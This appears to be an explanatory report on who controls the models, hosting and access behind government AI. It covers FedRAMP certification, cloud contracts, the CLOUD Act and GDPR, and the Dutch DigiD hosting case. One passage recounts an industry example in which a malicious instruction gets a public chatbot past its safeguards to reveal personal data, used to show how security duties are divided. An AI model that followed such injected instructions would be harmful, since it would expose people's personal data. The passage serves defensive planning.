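# Who controls the trained models, hosting environments and access behind government AI

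## What a government controls when it uses a trained model

Government agencies use artificial intelligence models to summarise case files, draft letters, search regulations and answer questions from the public. They rarely build these models themselves. One company trained the model, another may run the servers, and a foreign state may have legal authority over either of them. Control therefore includes several separate powers: seeing what officials type into the system, altering the model, switching the service off and deciding who may use it. Law and contracts determine part of who holds these powers, and the rest depends on how a model works, particularly where the trained model runs.

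### From training to use

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that record those strengths. During training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. An ordinary department cannot spend that much on an assistant for its staff, so it starts with weights that someone else has produced.

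Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. A health service might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and a benefits agency might use its own past decision letters. This changes the model's weights and needs far less computing than the initial training. A service can also behave differently while its weights stay the same, because the model is only one component of it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. The company can change what users receive by tightening a filter.

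Inference means running a trained model on new input. The chips that do this must hold the model's weights in memory and receive the user's text, so whoever operates the machines can normally read the text unless special hardware prevents it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Developers can release an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run under a licence, or offer a hosted model, which stays on a provider's servers and which customers use over a network.

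### The layers beneath a public service

Several layers lie between a caseworker's screen and the chips that compute an answer, and a different organisation can run each one. A data centre houses the chips and supplies electricity, cooling and network links. Cloud software divides the machines among customers and keeps each customer's work separate. The model runs on top of that, and the application, such as a case-management screen, assembles the question, sends it to the model and displays the reply. User accounts determine who can log in and what each person can see.

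Industry frameworks divide the layers differently, usually to allocate security duties. Microsoft's guidance to cloud customers has three layers: platform, application and usage. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry AI security coalition CoSAI, has five, adding one for the customer's information and one for the supply of the model. The model layer matters here because it separates the organisation that trained the model (the developer) from the organisation that runs the servers hosting it (the provider). CoSAI confusingly calls the developer the "model provider". One company can be both developer and provider, as OpenAI is when it sells access to its models directly. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, where Microsoft is the provider and OpenAI only the developer.

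CoSAI illustrates how responsibility is divided with an attack in which a malicious instruction gets past a public chatbot's safeguards and makes it reveal personal data. The model's developer is responsible for its weakness to such instructions, the cloud company for keeping customers' systems apart, and the firm that built the chatbot for checking inputs and limiting what the bot could access. The organisation that deployed it should have classified the data and set the access rules. CoSAI's principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but its matrix for fully managed applications lists the customer's role as "shared" in four of the five layers, so the contract still has to specify who does what within each layer. A contract can also make the agency accountable for a service that another company can change or switch off.

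### Four powers, three arrangements

Control over a government AI system can be divided into four powers. The power to read the data belongs to anyone who can see the questions, files and answers that pass through the system. The power to change the model covers fine-tuning it, replacing it with another version and, in practice, changing the filters and instructions around it. The power to stop the service belongs to anyone who can shut down the servers, withdraw the model or close the account. The power to decide who may use the service is shared, because a provider accepts or refuses the agency as a customer and the agency gives accounts to its staff.

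Suppose a benefits agency wants to give its caseworkers an assistant that summarises a claimant's medical evidence, finds the relevant rule and drafts a decision letter. The agency can (a) call a developer's hosted model over the network, (b) use the same model in a cloud region reserved for government, or (c) run an open-weight model on its own servers.

If the agency uses a model hosted by the developer, it sends extracts from claimants' files with every question to servers that the developer runs or rents. The developer is then also the provider and has the technical means to exercise all four powers, and the contract is the main limit on how it uses them. The agency still controls what it sends and which staff have accounts. CoSAI lists lock-in and limited visibility into the model's behaviour among the risks of such managed services. But the agency needs no staff who can run a model,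 which may be the deciding factor for a small department.

When an agency uses a model in a government cloud region, the model's developer does not receive the agency's data. Under its general Azure terms, Microsoft does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. Authorised Microsoft employees may still read prompts that its monitoring has flagged as possible abuse, although eligible customers can apply to remove this human review. Microsoft may also suspend or end a customer's access after severe or recurring abuse. In Azure Government, the version of its cloud for US public bodies, Microsoft runs only part of the abuse monitoring and passes some of the responsibility to the agency.

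A government region protects an agency from unannounced changes to a model's weights, but it does not let the agency keep using the model indefinitely. Microsoft fixes the weights of a generally available model in Azure Government, then retires the model 18 months after its commercial launch, after which every request to it fails. Customers receive at least 60 days' notice, and Microsoft moves some types of deployment to a successor automatically. Using a government region also does not guarantee that all processing happens inside it. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* described a design in 2023 in which agencies' data stayed in the government cloud while their queries went to a model in the commercial cloud.

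In the third arrangement, the agency holds the weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues for open weights in government because no vendor can withdraw the model, and the agency can fine-tune it on secret data in an air-gapped system, one cut off from outside networks. The first point holds for a copy already downloaded, provided the agency complies with the licence. The paper also claims that a government cannot verify what it cannot inspect. This claim needs qualification, because holding the weights allows unlimited testing, but nobody can yet predict everything a model will do by reading them.

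The table shows who holds each power in practice, using Azure's terms as the example for the government region. Other suppliers' terms differ.

| Power | Developer's hosted model | Same model in a government region | Open-weight model on the agency's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the data | Developer, within the contract | Provider, in limited cases; the developer has no access | Agency |
| Change the model | Developer | Provider, with versions that the developer trains | Agency, by fine-tuning or replacement |
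| Stop the service | Developer or agency | Provider or agency | Agency |
| Decide who may use it | Developer admits the agency; agency admits staff | Provider admits the agency; agency admits staff | Agency, within the licence |

Even in the last column, the agency lacks full control because it still depends on outsiders. American firms design most of the advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, 2025, *Sovereign AI*), so replacement parts come through a supply chain that few governments influence. The hardware also has running costs, including electricity. A single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts before cooling (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026, *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*). Smaller open-weight models fit on one such server, while the largest need several.

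In most countries, an agency that wants to rent AI capacity from a public cloud has to look abroad. An academic count summarised in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found AI chips in 132 of 225 public cloud regions, spread over 33 countries. The count leaves out any machines that states own themselves.

Updates and skills are harder to secure with a single purchase. A downloaded model stays the same while benefit rules change and attackers find new weaknesses. The agency must then retrain, test and monitor the model, or wait for a new version from the developer, which may never come. Singh and Sengupta warn that a model under national control at the start can acquire foreign dependencies through successive updates and links to outside services. Microsoft advises that only organisations with deep expertise in data science, security and AI ethics should build custom models. Microsoft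 sells the managed alternative, so it has an interest in giving this advice. Still, an agency cannot make effective use of its power to change a model if it has nobody able to test the fine-tuned version.

### Legal control and operational control

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal from operational sovereignty, which the word "sovereignty" tends to conflate. Legal sovereignty concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership of the data and the model. Operational sovereignty is the ability to observe the system, make decisions about it, check those decisions and carry them out. The benefits agency can have either without the other. In the government region, it may own every file and hold a contract that its own courts will enforce, yet it cannot keep a retired model running. On its own servers, it can run the model even for purposes the licence forbids.

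A data residency rule requires files to stay on national territory, but it still allows a foreign company to manage the servers, and a foreign state may have the legal power to give that company orders. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites empirical studies in which judging control by data location or policy overstated actual control, which depended on ownership, supply chains and the physical deployment of the machines.

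Cruzes uses the distinction to assess a deployment in four layers: the physical infrastructure, the monitoring of its state, the control software that makes decisions, and the execution of those decisions. A weakness in a lower layer limits control in every layer above it. The benefits agency could usefully ask whether it sees its own usage records or only the vendor's summary of them, whether it can enforce its rules if the vendor's management system is unavailable, and whether it keeps an audit log that nobody outside can edit. Cruzes expects most deployments to reach only partial sovereignty because of global supply chains. The framework is qualitative, and Cruzes works for Ciena, a maker of optical network equipment, though he writes in a personal capacity. The framework's emphasis on fibre routes and energy suits a national operator, but a single agency has more to gain from focusing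 on the model and the accounts.

Singh and Sengupta treat the question of how much dependence a country should accept as an optimisation problem. Let O stand for openness to foreign suppliers and partners, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The benefit of openness, g·ln(1 + kO), grows more slowly as O increases, while the harm from exposure, pO, grows at a constant rate. With a weight α on sovereignty and a sensitivity λ to risk, the best level is O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k. It rises with the benefits g and falls as the harm p or the sensitivity λ increases. If the formula gives a value below 0, the best choice is isolation, and if it gives a value above 1, the best choice is complete openness. Their preference for "managed interdependence" therefore depends on the values entered for each country, and the shapes of the two curves are assumptions of the model.

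### Governing through computing power

Compute governance works at the bottom layer, steering AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting the chips and data centres it needs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why chips suit this purpose. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because suppliers can withhold a physical object from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. They are quantifiable because officials can measure and verify how much computing power someone has. Finally, a few companies dominate key steps in chip production, so regulators have few firms to deal with. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms can weaken such controls,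 that some dangerous specialised models need little computing power, and that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone. An assistant for caseworkers running on a server or two would fall well below the industrial scale they have in mind, even though its chips come from the same few companies.

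## Approving a hosting service and deciding who may log in

A US agency needs two approvals before its caseworkers can use a hosted model. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs, certifies the hosting service. The agency then authorises its own system that will use the service. FedRAMP collects the security evidence once so that every agency can reuse it, but each agency still decides whether the evidence is good enough for its own data.

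Officials used to call both FedRAMP's approval and an agency's separate approval "authorization". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now calls its own step "certification" to avoid confusion with the agency's Authorization to Operate. Many company announcements still use "authorization" for the FedRAMP step.

### How an agency authorises a service

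The agency first rates the harm that would follow if outsiders read the information in its own system, if someone altered it or if it became unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and according to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, the highest one applies to the whole system. A day's outage of the benefits assistant might do little damage, but a leak of medical evidence could seriously harm claimants, so the system would probably rate at least moderate.

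FedRAMP used the same three words for cloud services until May 2026, when it replaced them with four certification classes. The class depends on how much evidence the provider has agreed to supply, and how often. FedRAMP warns agencies not to treat the class as a security rating, because some companies with excellent security choose Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones. The table lists the uses for which FedRAMP presumes each class offers enough evidence. No class covers systems that process classified information.

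| Class | Presumed adequate for |
|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing and uses of very low risk, such as processing public information |
| B | Most low-impact systems, and some moderate or high ones with compensating controls |
| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems, and some high ones with compensating controls |
| D | Most systems at any impact level |

A compensating control is a substitute safeguard. For example, the benefits agency could strip names and case numbers from medical evidence before sending it to a Class B service, though a rare diagnosis can still identify a person. A Class C service would be simpler.

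The agency then reads the provider's certification package, applies the security settings that the provider recommends and records which parts of the system it will run itself. An authorizing official signs the Authorization to Operate letter, accepting the risk on the agency's behalf, and the agency must send FedRAMP a copy (FedRAMP, 2026). The cloud service is usually only one component of the agency's system, so the official is also responsible for the case-management screen, the link to the claims database and the staff accounts.

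Under the US Code section reproduced by CustomsMobile, an agency must presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for its own authorisation. Under FedRAMP's rules, an agency may not require more information from a certified provider unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The agency may still ask questions that only clarify the existing evidence.

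There is a good case for this restriction. Without it, a provider would have to answer a different questionnaire for every department, and small agencies would have to assess cloud platforms that they lack the staff to understand. Small providers might not enter the market. But the restriction limits what the authorizing official can demand to see, even though that official remains accountable for the risk. The rule's heading refers to security requirements, so the rule may not stop an agency from asking how accurate a model is on benefits questions. An agency that wants such evidence would be wise to ask for it during procurement, before coming to depend on the service.

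### What FedRAMP inspects

FedRAMP runs two kinds of assessment. The older, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of a federal catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP describes it as a point-in-time assessment based mainly on filed paperwork. The newer, 20x, relies on automated checks that a provider can repeat continuously. To show that it removes former employees' accounts, a provider under 20x would supply evidence from its account system instead of the description it might submit under Rev5.

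The checks in 20x centre on what FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators, statements about outcomes that the provider must support with evidence. For Class A, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) include automated management of accounts and privileges, and sign-in without passwords where feasible. Otherwise, the provider must use strong passwords with a phishing-resistant second factor. It must also encrypt or otherwise protect information, limit network traffic, log and monitor modifications to the service, and regularly review its staff training and incident-handling procedures.

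These indicators mostly concern the power to read the data and have less to do with the power to change the model. If a company leaves an old administrator's account open, an outsider can use it to get into every customer's files, and good account management prevents this. A provider that replaces a model should have a log entry for the change, but none of the Class A indicators measures whether the new model answers benefits questions better or worse than the old one.

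Class A has fewer requirements than the other classes. FedRAMP designed it for commercial products that already have a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how a company's controls worked over several months. FedRAMP describes the class as transitory and does not count the SOC 2 report towards a higher class. Agencies should not authorise a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking Class B, C or D.

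### Checking the service after approval

Hosting services change after they are certified, so FedRAMP also requires regular reports. Under FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), a provider must send agencies an Ongoing Certification Report every three months. It lists changes to the certification evidence, changes planned for the next three months, security incidents and the agencies that use the product directly. Reports for the higher classes also cover vulnerabilities that the provider has decided to accept. Class C and D providers must hold a quarterly meeting where agencies can ask about the report, while for Class B the meeting is only recommended.

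The reports help only if someone reads them. FedRAMP's monitoring rules require agencies to review each one, but its rules on agency use only recommend it. FedRAMP also advises providers to spread their reports across the quarter, because hundreds arriving in the same week would overwhelm agencies that use many services. A small benefits agency may have one security officer for dozens of products, who could easily miss a planned change to a model.

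Many of these rules are new. Providers seeking a first 20x certification have had to follow the monitoring rules since 4 July 2026, but those already certified under 20x have until at least January 2027 to comply, and those under Rev5 until April 2027. New rules on finding and reporting vulnerabilities take effect on 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP.

FedRAMP also tests whether providers respond to it. On 7 July 2026 it emailed the security contacts of certified services and followed up with those that did not reply. It received answers for 652 services and none for 10, which it placed in remediation pending revocation of their certificates. Replying to an email is weak evidence of good security, but failing to reply for a week is a serious warning. The power to revoke certificates also gives FedRAMP some influence over whether a service continues, since an agency that relied on a revoked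 certificate would have to reconsider its own authorisation.

### FedRAMP 20x and the priority for AI

GSA announced 20x in March 2025 to shorten a process that companies found slow and expensive. Previously, a cloud company usually needed an agency sponsor before FedRAMP would begin. This hindered AI developers because an agency has little reason to sponsor a product it cannot yet use. FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* reports that OpenAI had at one point asked the US foreign aid agency, its first enterprise customer, for help with the process.

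On 12 August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the heads of IT across federal agencies, asked FedRAMP to give priority to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. Six days later, FedRAMP (2025) published five criteria. A service had to:

1. Offer business features, including single sign-on, automatic account provisioning, role-based access and real-time analytics.
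2. Keep customers' data separate and protected, and keep any model information derived from training on that data inside the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise.
3. Show demand from at least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, or have a specific recommendation from the Council.
4. Be available through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts from which agencies can buy.
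5. Be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The second criterion covers who can read the data as well as the weights. If an agency fine-tunes a model on past decision letters, the weights can carry information from those letters, and the criterion keeps the weights from leaving without permission. None of the five criteria covers the model's accuracy or how much notice a supplier must give before withdrawing it.

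ChatGPT became the first service on the priority list on 2 September 2025, and OpenAI planned to complete the lowest level of 20x by early November. The FedRAMP Marketplace, the public register of certified services, lists 9 January 2026 as its certification date. This was probably at the Low level, because GSA expected its first three priority AI services to reach that level in January and OpenAI did not announce Moderate until 27 April. OpenAI (2026) said in that announcement that use remained subject to each agency's own policies and authorisation decisions.

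The first step therefore took about 18 weeks instead of roughly nine. The federal government shut down from 1 October to 13 November, and FedRAMP could not meet providers during that time. Without those six weeks, the step still took about 12. Demand was part of the problem. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the programme received 26 complete submissions in its first pilot and reviewed only 13 of them during that phase. GSA had also warned that its focus on quick authorisations would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

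By November 2026, the leading suppliers had reached different stages of approval. Perplexity, whose product combines a language model with web search, had become the first company to earn a full Class C certificate under the final 20x rules (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). OpenAI held a pilot certificate in the same class. Google had obtained a Class B certificate on 21 January (FedRAMP, *Gemini for Government*) and also held the High level under the older process (Google Cloud, *FedRAMP overview*). Anthropic had begun the 20x process with at least one product.

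| Service | 20x status in November 2026 | Other FedRAMP status |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full Class C | Earlier pilot certificate |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Pilot Class C | None listed with the 20x certificate |
| Gemini for Government | Pilot Class B | High, under Rev5, as part of Google Cloud |
| Anthropic | In process | Depends on the cloud that hosts its models |

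A certificate applies to a hosting service, so a developer without one can still offer its models to agencies through another company's certified cloud, as OpenAI did through Azure Government. An agency should therefore check whether the hosting provider's certificate covers the particular model service, not just who developed the model.

Class C also currently covers two levels of scrutiny. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that the final rules require more assurance than the pilot did, and that 26 companies received pilot certificates while FedRAMP was developing the final rules. Agencies were already using Perplexity under its pilot certificate. Since 21 October 2026, the Marketplace has labelled pilot certificates separately.

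FedRAMP argues that it needed pilots to develop an assessment based on measured outcomes, and that they gave agencies access to products they could not otherwise have used. This is a reasonable point, since many agencies would otherwise have had no approved assistant. But FedRAMP cannot yet show how the faster route worked in practice. It claims "wide-scale usage" of pilot products but, as Will reports, admits that it lacks the data to demonstrate this in the Marketplace. OpenAI's entry there listed one agency authorisation and Google's 20x entry listed two. Those counts may be incomplete because they depend on agencies sending in their letters. Without reliable figures on use and incidents, nobody can tell whether services approved quickly have caused more trouble than those approved slowly.

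### Accounts, roles and logs

Once the authorizing official approves the hosting service, the agency decides which of its staff can use the model. Single sign-on lets employees use their ordinary agency login. The agency's directory can also create and remove accounts automatically through the SCIM standard. An employee who leaves should then lose access to the model when the agency closes their directory entry, without anyone having to remember to cancel a separate login.

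Role-based access sets each person's permissions according to their job. A caseworker might be able to summarise the files assigned to her, a supervisor might see their team's usage, and only an administrator might connect the model to a new database. The permissions have to cover the documents as well as the chat window. If the assistant searches the whole claims archive for a caseworker, she can obtain files through it that the case-management system would block her from opening.

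Separate systems handle these steps, and their records can differ. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that a user can appear in the synchronised directory but lack access to the ChatGPT workspace, because the administrator must also assign the product and the right sign-in method. Workspace access does not include access to the API, the interface through which an agency's own software calls the model. This separation is useful because few caseworkers need to write programs that send files in bulk.

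OpenAI also separates certified and commercial traffic by address. A FedRAMP customer's software must send its requests to a government endpoint, and requests sent to the commercial endpoint fail with an error. This protects the agency from a configuration mistake, but not from an employee pasting a file into a personal account on the public version of ChatGPT, where none of the agency's controls apply. The agency has to prevent that through its own network rules, training and, perhaps most effectively, an approved tool that is good enough to use.

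The approved version of a service can lag behind the public one, which makes choosing a service harder. OpenAI offers its flagship models to FedRAMP customers but not its image, speech or life-science models. Its certified ChatGPT searches stored copies of web pages, so a caseworker looking for a benefits rule might find an outdated version. Perplexity's certified service searches the live web. A department whose rules change often may value live search more than a better score on a general reasoning test.

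Staff cannot reliably tell from a product's name what data they may enter. Google Cloud says its Gemini for Government deployment at 20x Class B covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity. Agencies with moderate- or high-impact data have to follow separate deployment guidance. A caseworker sees "Gemini" in either case and cannot be expected to know which deployment it is. The agency needs to configure the correct service and state plainly whether staff may enter medical evidence.

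Logs let the agency check afterwards what people did. The FedRAMP indicator on change logging covers changes the provider makes to the service, but an agency investigating a leaked file needs to know which employee opened it, what the model retrieved and where the answer went. OpenAI leaves the retention period for conversations to the customer's workspace policy and offers an interface for compliance tools, so an agency that must keep a record of how it reached a decision has to set that policy itself. It should also keep its own copy of the records, because Cruzes's test requires an audit log that outsiders cannot edit, and a log held only by the provider fails that test.

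An agency can lose some of these records when it moves from a commercial account to a certified one. OpenAI's one-time migration copies eligible conversations but not the files attached to them. Links to those files may still appear in the conversations but no longer work. An agency that began with a commercial pilot therefore needs to save its documents before closing the old workspace.

### Gateways that offer several models

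A central gateway lets agencies use models from different companies in one place. GSA launched USAi, its gateway for civilian agencies, in August 2025. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) describes a shared platform where agencies can compare models side by side, at no up-front cost, and track usage on dashboards. GSA presents it as a place to experiment before buying, so an agency that wants to use a model in casework may still need its own contract and authorisation. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a gateway for its workforce, in December 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first model.

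Gateways make it easier to change suppliers. If the benefits agency connects its case-management system to a gateway, the operator can replace one model with another without the agency rebuilding the connection. The agency would still have to retest its prompts, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. A gateway can also apply one set of logins, filters and logs to every model, which helps agencies with few technical staff the most.

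The gateway's operator acquires some of the four powers in return. Depending on how it builds the platform, it may be able to see what staff ask, remove a model or shut the platform down. The benefits agency would then depend on another part of government as well as on the developer and the cloud provider. This may be an improvement, since GSA answers to the same government, but an agency that handles sensitive claims should ask what the dashboards record and who can open them. FedRAMP is still adapting its rules to services that one agency runs for others. On 16 November 2026 it announced a pilot of a new certification, Class G, connected with its proposals on offerings by government.

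China has reportedly gone further towards central provision. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission issued guidance on large models in government affairs, which is said to favour shared deployment at higher levels of government over separate systems in each locality. The case for this is strong where local offices lack chips and skilled staff. A county that buys its own server and model may have nobody to maintain them, while a provincial platform can spread the cost across many counties. But the higher level then controls admission, updates and possibly the logs, and a platform failure interrupts work in every office that uses it.

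France's digital directorate, DINUM, developed Albert on open-weight models for use across public bodies. The state therefore acts as the provider, and DINUM, or whoever runs the servers for it, decides which version other agencies receive. Those agencies do not have to rely on a foreign supplier, but they depend on a central department whose budget and priorities they do not control.

### What approval covers and what it leaves to the agency

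FedRAMP approval gives an agency evidence about the security of a model's hosting environment. This evidence is valuable because even a well-behaved model can expose every claimant's file if its server is badly protected. But the benefits assistant could run in a properly encrypted Class C service, with perfect account management, and still consistently misread the rule on partial disability. The agency has to find such errors by testing the assistant on past cases whose correct outcomes it knows, and by repeating the test whenever the provider changes the model.

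An approved service can still depend on other companies. A hosted assistant may call a search service or send records to a support tool, each with its own security. Since 2 November 2026, the FedRAMP Marketplace has listed the third-party resources included in a product's assessment and separated those with FedRAMP certificates from those without. The list helps an authorizing official see where data may go, but the official still has to decide whether it should go there. FedRAMP recommends that agencies consider these resources when they authorize a service and afterwards.

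The security assessment does not cover what officials may ask the model to do or what the service costs. Permitted uses depend on laws and contracts such as those at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Perplexity offers its government product for $0.25 per agency until 31 March 2027, and FedRAMP's certificate does not set the price after that date.

Certification also does not oblige a supplier to keep a model available. A provider can hold a valid certificate and still retire a model that an agency's service depends on, as Microsoft's retirement schedule in Azure Government shows. FedRAMP's quarterly reports may warn an agency of a change, but they do not give it a right to refuse. An agency that cannot tolerate a gap in service has to authorise a second service in advance, because the notice period may be shorter than the time it needs to assess a replacement.

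## Where the servers stand and whose law reaches them

Most companies that FedRAMP certifies are subject to American law. When a Dutch or French agency rents an American model, however, its supplier must also obey a government over which the agency has no say. Many governments respond with data residency rules, but a state with jurisdiction over a company can still give it orders wherever its servers are.

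Storing a Dutch agency's files on a disk in Amsterdam lets Dutch inspectors enter the building and Dutch courts order the operator to preserve the files, and it keeps police in another country from seizing the machine. But cloud administrators work remotely. An engineer in Seattle with the right credentials can copy a file stored in Amsterdam as easily as one stored in Virginia, and a US court that can give orders to the engineer's employer may obtain the file without anyone entering the Netherlands.

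### What the CLOUD Act allows

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. In 2013 US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for the emails, and it refused to hand them over. A federal appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress passed the act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled on the case.

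The US CLOUD Act applies to companies that provide communication services, such as email, or that store and process data for the public. According to Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus*, a company that receives a valid order must produce the information in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. Possession and custody cover files the company holds for itself or for a customer. Control is broader, and some US courts define it as a legal right to obtain the documents, others as the practical ability to get them. An American parent usually has both the right and the ability to obtain files from a subsidiary it owns outright, so setting up a Dutch company to run the Dutch servers does not by itself protect the files from a US order. A European company that does enough business in the United States can also come under the jurisdiction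 of American courts.

US officials need the same legal process for data stored abroad as for data stored in the United States, so they cannot use the Act to browse foreign databases. They normally need a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause, to get the contents of messages, but a subpoena may be enough for basic account details. A provider also cannot hand over data it no longer has, so an AI service that deletes questions and answers immediately exposes less than one that keeps them for several weeks to check for abuse.

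Under the Act, a provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow an order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge weighs factors including the importance of the data to the investigation, the penalties the provider would face abroad and whether investigators could get the information another way. A foreign government can qualify only if it has an executive agreement with the United States. Without one, the provider has to rely on comity, a general doctrine under which American judges weigh foreign law against US interests. Congress left that doctrine in place, but a judge who applies it may still order disclosure.

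In both procedures, the provider brings the challenge. The customer depends on the provider's willingness to do so and may not know there is anything to challenge, because a court can forbid the provider from telling the customer.

Executive agreements under the CLOUD Act also let foreign police get the contents of messages directly from US companies. Without an agreement, American law generally stops the companies from handing them over, and the police must ask the US government for legal assistance, which may take months. *Leverage the CLOUD Act To Protect Encryption* (Goodlatte and Nojeim, 2025) describes an agreement as a way round US warrant requirements for foreign investigations that do not target Americans. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The United States is evidently not the only state that gives companies orders about data abroad. Britain ordered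 Apple to compromise the encryption of its cloud backups, and Apple withdrew the encrypted service from the UK and challenged the order. Because of the British order, Goodlatte, who helped write the Act as a congressman, now wants Congress to tighten the Act.

An agreement with the Netherlands or the EU would give American providers a clearer right to object on behalf of Dutch customers and give Dutch police faster access to data in the United States. It would not change the rule on possession, custody and control.

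### The opposite duty in European law

A provider that obeys an American order can break European law. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's or authority's demand for personal data has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article does not rule out the regulation's other grounds for transferring data. According to Biometric Update, the foreign demand alone is not a sufficient ground under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators.

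The Board also considered the more likely case, in which an American parent company receives the order and then asks its European subsidiary for the files. Article 48 does not cover that request, because it comes from a company rather than a foreign authority. The subsidiary must still comply with the GDPR's other rules on processing data and sending it abroad.

For non-personal data, such as an internal policy draft with no names in it, the corresponding rule is Article 32 of the EU's 2023 Data Act. It requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. Where no international agreement applies, a provider may comply with a foreign request only if the foreign legal system requires such requests to be reasoned and proportionate, lets the provider object before a court, and allows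 that court to consider interests that EU law protects. The provider must then release only the minimum data and tell the customer first. It may delay this notice if the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is necessary, which would cover many CLOUD Act orders.

Neither article takes away a US court's power over an American company. A provider ordered to hand over data may face contempt proceedings in the US if it refuses, and a GDPR fine of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover if it complies. The prospect of a fine can give a company a reason to contest orders it would otherwise obey, and an argument to put to the American judge. But the regulator can impose a fine only if it learns of the disclosure.

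### DigiD and the sale of Solvinity

In 2026 the Dutch government had to decide how much of this exposure to accept for DigiD, the login that more than 16 million people use for tax, health care, pensions and municipal services. DigiD is not an AI service, but hosting it raises the same question as hosting an AI model. The government IT agency Logius is responsible for DigiD, and the Amsterdam company Solvinity manages the platform it runs on. That platform also carries MijnOverheid, the government's portal for official messages and personal records. DigiD itself does not store medical or financial files, but Security Management's *Kabinet blokkeert Amerikaanse overname van DigiD-leverancier Solvinity* reports that internal security analyses found a supplier in Solvinity's position could in some cases reach personal data in MijnOverheid.

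Kyndryl, an IT services company headquartered in New York, announced in November 2025 that it intended to buy Solvinity for about €100 million. According to written questions and answers in the Dutch parliament (Kathmann and Van Marum, 2025, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*), Solvinity had told the director of Logius in March, under embargo, that its owner was looking for a buyer. The interior ministry learned the buyer's name only on the day the media reported it.

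Van Marum, then state secretary at the ministry, told parliament that American law would, at least in theory, let US authorities obtain data held by a US company's subsidiary on servers abroad. He also cited research that put the chance of European citizens' data being disclosed under the CLOUD Act as low. He added that Solvinity already gave some departments access to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and that its sale to Kyndryl would not change that risk. In February 2026 he told parliament in the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) that the government's lawyers had confirmed that Solvinity, under Kyndryl, would be subject to certain US laws that apply abroad.

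Meanwhile the government had to renew its contract with Solvinity, the company it was worried about. The contract ran to August 2026 and could be extended once more. On 27 March Van Marum's successor, Van der Burg, approved the extension to 6 August 2028. He explained in answers to Kathmann, Stoffer and colleagues (2026), in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, that Logius lacked the knowledge and staff to run the platform itself, and that a new operator would need 6 to 12 months to take it over, after a tender. Three citizens asked a court in The Hague to stop the renewal. The judge refused in May because their claim that another company could take over within a few months was too vague, according to Techzine's *Court rules Solvinity can keep maintaining Dutch digital identity platform*. The state would have depended on Solvinity's expertise for that period whoever owned the company.

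The competition authority had cleared the sale, but security was outside its remit. The Investment Screening Bureau considered that question and advised a complete ban. Willemijn Aerdts, state secretary for economic affairs, imposed the ban on 25 May 2026 after receiving serious indications that the parties were about to complete the deal. She acted under a chapter of the Telecommunications Act that lets the government forbid a controlling stake that could threaten the public interest.

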